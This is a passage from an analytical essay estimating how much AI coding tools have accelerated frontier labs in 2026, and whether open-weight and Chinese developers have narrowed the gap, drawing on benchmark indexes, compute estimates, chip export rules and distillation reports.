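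Suppose a company in the example above trains no new base model in the first two years. Its loss stays the same in those years and then falls by 0.66 in the third, more than four times the 0.15 fall that year at a company that trains a new model every year. Both companies end up with the same loss. A backlog of unused improvements can be used up only once, so if it was the main cause of the rapid fall, the decline should slow again. If AI assistance was the main cause, the loss could keep falling quickly.

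The two readings also differ in how much compute they imply progress needs. Larger training runs reduce the loss by using more compute, while better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss. Outsiders would need to know the training compute behind each point in OpenAI's record to tell the two apart.

### Better methods and smaller training runs

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

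Kaplan could see the true numbers for Claude, which outsiders could only guess. Outsiders who overestimate a model's training compute give too little credit to the methods behind it, and Kaplan's figures suggest that researchers using such overestimates have underrated Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency. The figures are also somewhat at odds with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that training compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, though that study ended in March 2025 and covered many developers.

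A run of 10^26 operations is still large for a small developer, at 25 times the number Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because an efficient final run may depend on thousands of earlier experiments.

Kaplan's post also graphs Anthropic's pretraining loss. One commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the post, reads the graph as confirming that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run. If so, any difference in capability between them came from later training, which pretraining loss does not measure. A developer can therefore make progress while its pretraining loss stays the same, so OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's AECI record are not directly comparable.

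Lifland also notes that the post mentions an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, while the best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. At 29 points a year, the difference is about three months of progress. Another commenter thinks the internal score is on trend, so Anthropic's faster pace seems to have lasted into December.

### What each advance cost

None of these companies has published both the number of advances it made and the labour and compute it used to make them. Depending on its cause, Anthropic's faster progress could have taken very different amounts of labour and compute per advance. The table assumes that Anthropic's researchers find better methods 2.5 times as fast as on the old trend, and that hiring continues at its old rate. In each column, 100% is what an advance of the same size would have needed on the old trend.

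| Cause of the acceleration | Human labour per advance | Experiment compute per advance |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up researchers, and experiment compute grows as before | 40% | 40% |
| AI speeds up researchers, and experiment compute grows as much as their effective labour | 40% | 100% |
| A late gain from reinforcement learning, with no extra labour or compute | 40% | 40% |

Coding tools reduce the compute per advance only in the first row. In the second, Anthropic makes faster progress with less human labour per advance, but saves no experiment compute. In the third, compute and labour per advance both fall for reasons other than coding tools, and these reductions may not continue once researchers have used up the easiest improvements in reinforcement learning.

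These figures leave out the compute for running agents. If agents used half as much compute as all experiments did on the old trend, the total compute per advance would rise from 40% to 60% of the old amount in the first row, and from 100% to 120% in the second. Similarly, if Anthropic employed twice as many researchers as on the old trend, the human labour per advance would rise from 40% to 80% of the old amount.

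The public evidence that the pace has changed is stronger than the evidence that each advance now takes less compute. Even the change of pace is well established only for tasks with clear answers, and it might be smaller for research that depends on judgement. To choose between the first two rows, outsiders would need to know how much compute Anthropic used for experiments each quarter, and how much its agents used on top of that.

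## Whether the gap between large developers and the rest has narrowed

If coding tools reduce large developers' advantage, smaller developers should have sped up more than Anthropic and OpenAI, and their models should be getting closer to the best proprietary ones. Researchers usually measure this gap as the time since a leading proprietary model first scored as well as the best model from a smaller developer. By most such measures, the best open-weight models were three to seven months behind in the second half of 2026, compared with an average of about three months before coding agents were in wide use.

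### The lag in late 2026

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

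Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day each day, and will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind, compared with three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. The 90% confidence interval for the 2026 gap in points is 7 to 11, so the gap may not have changed. Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

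Open-weight models are further behind on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from autumn 2026 for cybersecurity and reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. The UK AI Security Institute has also tested cybersecurity and found a smaller gap than in its earlier evaluations, which had put open-weight models six to ten months behind.

| Measurement | When | How far open-weight models trail |
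|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI | average, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months, 7 points |
| Epoch AI, ECI | average, January–May 2026 | 4 months, 8 points |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, 31 points on a different index |

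The rule for deciding when a model has caught up can change the measured lag by months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5, which it beats, but five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro, which beats it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the first method overstates the lag and the second understates it, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

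Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag proprietary ones by four months. Its rule is lenient, counting an open-weight model as caught up unless the proprietary one is significantly better. If the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months.

### Catching up twice as fast, or not at all

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a much more hopeful trend for smaller developers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took in each era to match the first leading proprietary model. That time has halved with each era.

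| Era | First proprietary model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken | Average time between leading releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

The last column largely explains why Epoch AI finds no such improvement. SemiAnalysis measures how long it takes for an open-weight model to score as well as a given model, whatever the leaders have released in the meantime. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with a frontier that keeps moving. Dividing the catch-up time by the time between releases gives 2.4 new leading models in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Smaller developers match a given model much sooner than they used to, but by then the leaders are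 about as many releases ahead as before.

The halving also depends on which model each era's lag is measured from. The first era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was hardly the frontier even in March 2023, since GPT-4 came out the same month. Cloutier and colleagues also report that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last leading model of that era, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Using GPT-4o instead would make the three lags roughly 7, 8.5 and 4.8 months. In the third era, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis chose Opus 4.5 because most experts date the start of reliable agents to it, which is reasonable, but with GPT-5.2 the lag falls only from 8.5 months to 6, which is not a halving.

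The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. On the index Raschka uses, DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched a score first reached 130 days earlier, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, and DeepSeek needed another four months to close the gap. Raschka's lags at release also don't fall steadily. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A forum post, *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, compares the lag on two indexes. The lag seems to drop sharply at the end of the series on the index made by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but not on the ECI.

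Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how uneven a single model can be. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it took first place in a ranking of web-page coding based on human votes, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a test of expert mathematics, far behind the leaders. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest leading models. (CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre.)

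Public benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the published ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. It also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but their own staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

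Epoch AI's measure is better for judging whether the leaders' advantage has shrunk, because a developer competes with the models on sale now, not with the one that began an era. SemiAnalysis's measure is more useful for judging how long a new ability stays exclusive. That period seems to be getting shorter, though perhaps not by half each time.

The difference in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, and added that "the months are denser now". A four-month lag equals 5 index points at Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, and almost 10 at its recent pace of 29 points a year.

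### Models that outsiders can't test

These lags all start from a leading model's public release, but its developer had the model earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5 came out. Adding the 114 days gives a lag of more than nine months between when Anthropic may have had a model of that strength and when Amazon released one.

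Smaller developers also hold finished models for a while before releasing them, so comparing released models understates the gap only by the difference between the two groups' delays. That difference can still be large. Anthropic's best internal model in December was about three months of progress ahead of Fable 5.2, and counting it would increase Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from three months to about six.

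Unreleased models make the gap look smaller than it is, but they would make it falsely appear to be narrowing only if the leaders were holding models back for longer than they used to. GPT-4's delay was longer than the estimated delay for Fable 5, so slower releases probably don't fully explain SemiAnalysis's trend.

### The gap in compute

The meaning of a steady lag depends on how smaller developers' compute has changed relative to the leaders'. If they had a tenth of the leaders' compute in 2024 and still have a tenth, a steady lag only shows that they are improving at the same rate. If they now have a twentieth, they must have found ways to get more out of each chip than the leaders do.

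In April 2026, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, and thought this was why the capability lag had also stayed about the same. It found that the gap in training compute had grown somewhat, for both Chinese and open-weight developers. But that finding relies on estimates of the leaders' compute, and Kaplan's post suggests that outsiders' estimates for Claude are too high. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4-Pro, released in April 2026. That is about a tenth of the 10^26 that Kaplan gives as the upper limit for most of the year's Claude models.

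The leaders' total compute has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

Chinese AI start-ups are raising more money than before, but still far less than the largest American developers. The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that they raised about $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion in the same quarter.

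Chinese chips can't make up the difference soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Cottier (2026) found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of Huawei's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.

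The compute gap has therefore probably widened during 2026, though part of the leaders' new compute serves customers rather than research. If both sides used the same methods, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of about 15 months, as in the earlier example, and a twentyfold gap would mean about 20. The measured lags are much shorter, so smaller developers must be getting several times more from their compute than this simple calculation assumes. If the compute gap has grown while the lag has not, their relative efficiency has improved.

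That is the most favourable reading of the data for the claim about coding tools. But distillation and copying would produce the same pattern.

### Moonshot and the November chip rule

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may help to separate these causes. It requires a licence when an overseas data centre uses advanced American chips to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of compute. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. In July, Ferreira (2026) reported a US government claim that Moonshot had bought advanced Nvidia systems and rented others abroad (*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). By November, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to more Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

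Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would still have coding agents, including those it builds on its own models. If its forecast is right, agents can't make up for a large loss of compute, at least at a developer training models as large as Moonshot's.

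The forecast comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Moonshot has an obvious interest in how governments see the rule. We can also infer little from it about how well labour replaces compute until we know how much compute Moonshot would lose. Under the formula from "Whether saved labour can replace computing power", with equal weights and no change in labour, research would slow to half its pace if compute fell to 33% of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, to 25% at an elasticity of 1, or to 17% at an elasticity of 2. Outsiders don't know Moonshot's compute nearly well enough to tell which case applies.

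The delay might also have little to do with research. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that the next model, Kimi K4, is meant to be much larger than K3. A company with a quarter of the chips needs four times as long for the same training run, however quickly its agents write code.

Kimi K4's release date will nevertheless be a rough test. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would be due around January 2027 on the old schedule and in July 2027 or later on the slower one. If Moonshot loses most of its foreign chips and still releases a competitive K4 early in 2027, the case that labour and better methods can replace compute will look much stronger.

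Z.ai (Zhipu) is behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. An unnamed source quoted by The Business Times attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says its new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Scarcity may have encouraged better methods here, but so far the performance claim comes only from the company.

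### Chinese developers, start-ups and universities

"Smaller developers" covers organisations with very different resources, and they have not all gained in the same way since 2024.

Well-funded Chinese developers have gained the most. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the web-page coding ranking. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* reports that it also solved 93.4% of SWE-bench Verified in an independent test, against 95.0% for Fable 5. At the end of 2024, the best Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V3, had only just matched GPT-4o, and customers had little reason to use a Chinese open-weight model for difficult programming. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news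 report, gives a price of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, against $50 for Fable 5.

A few start-ups can now train a large, capable model from scratch soon after they are founded. Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started, released Inkling in July 2026. By the company's own measurement, Inkling solves 77.6% of SWE-bench Verified, about three times GPT-4o's score in 2024. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it scores 54.3%, far below Fable 5's 80.0%.

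Inkling was still expensive to train. It has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Few start-ups can pay for that. Most will benefit instead by adapting models like Inkling, which its developers released partly for that purpose.

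University groups and small nonprofit labs can now build useful specialised systems on top of other people's models. The five-person SERA team did so with 32 GPUs, and its coding agent scored about twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as GPT-4o had in 2024. These groups can also study much stronger models on their own machines. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match the performance of frontier models about a year later.

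Smaller developers are no nearer to training a frontier model, and may be further away. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators just to run Kimi K3, twice as many as SERA's team had for all its work.

### How much coding tools explain

Coding tools probably explain less of these gains than distillation, published methods and money do, although nobody seems to have measured their share directly. The timing weakens the case for coding tools, because open-weight models were about three months behind on average in the years up to October 2025, mostly before coding agents were in wide use, and four months behind in early 2026. Even on SemiAnalysis's measure, the first halving was complete by May 2025, the month Claude Code became generally available.

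Each of the three examples also has a more obvious cause. Moonshot had Nvidia's newest chips, and Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled". Thinking Machines had enough money to train at DeepSeek's scale and used designs that other developers had already published. SERA learned from Zhipu's models.

Distillation is the best-supported explanation, at least for the Chinese developers' progress. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs for training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the practice. Analysts quoted in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) say distillation isn't the only explanation, and efficient designs such as DeepSeek's support their view.

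Coding tools may still have stopped smaller developers from falling further behind. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled from late 2025, so a rival that stayed the same number of months behind must have sped up by a similar amount. Possible reasons include better coding agents, which smaller developers could buy or build, and stronger models to distil from.

It may soon be possible to tell whether distillation or coding agents helped Chinese developers more, because American companies are making distillation harder while still selling coding agents. If Chinese models fall further behind before the chip rule has had time to take effect, distillation probably helped more. Z.ai's missed release date is an early sign of this, but it is one delay at one company, and the account of its cause comes from one unnamed person.
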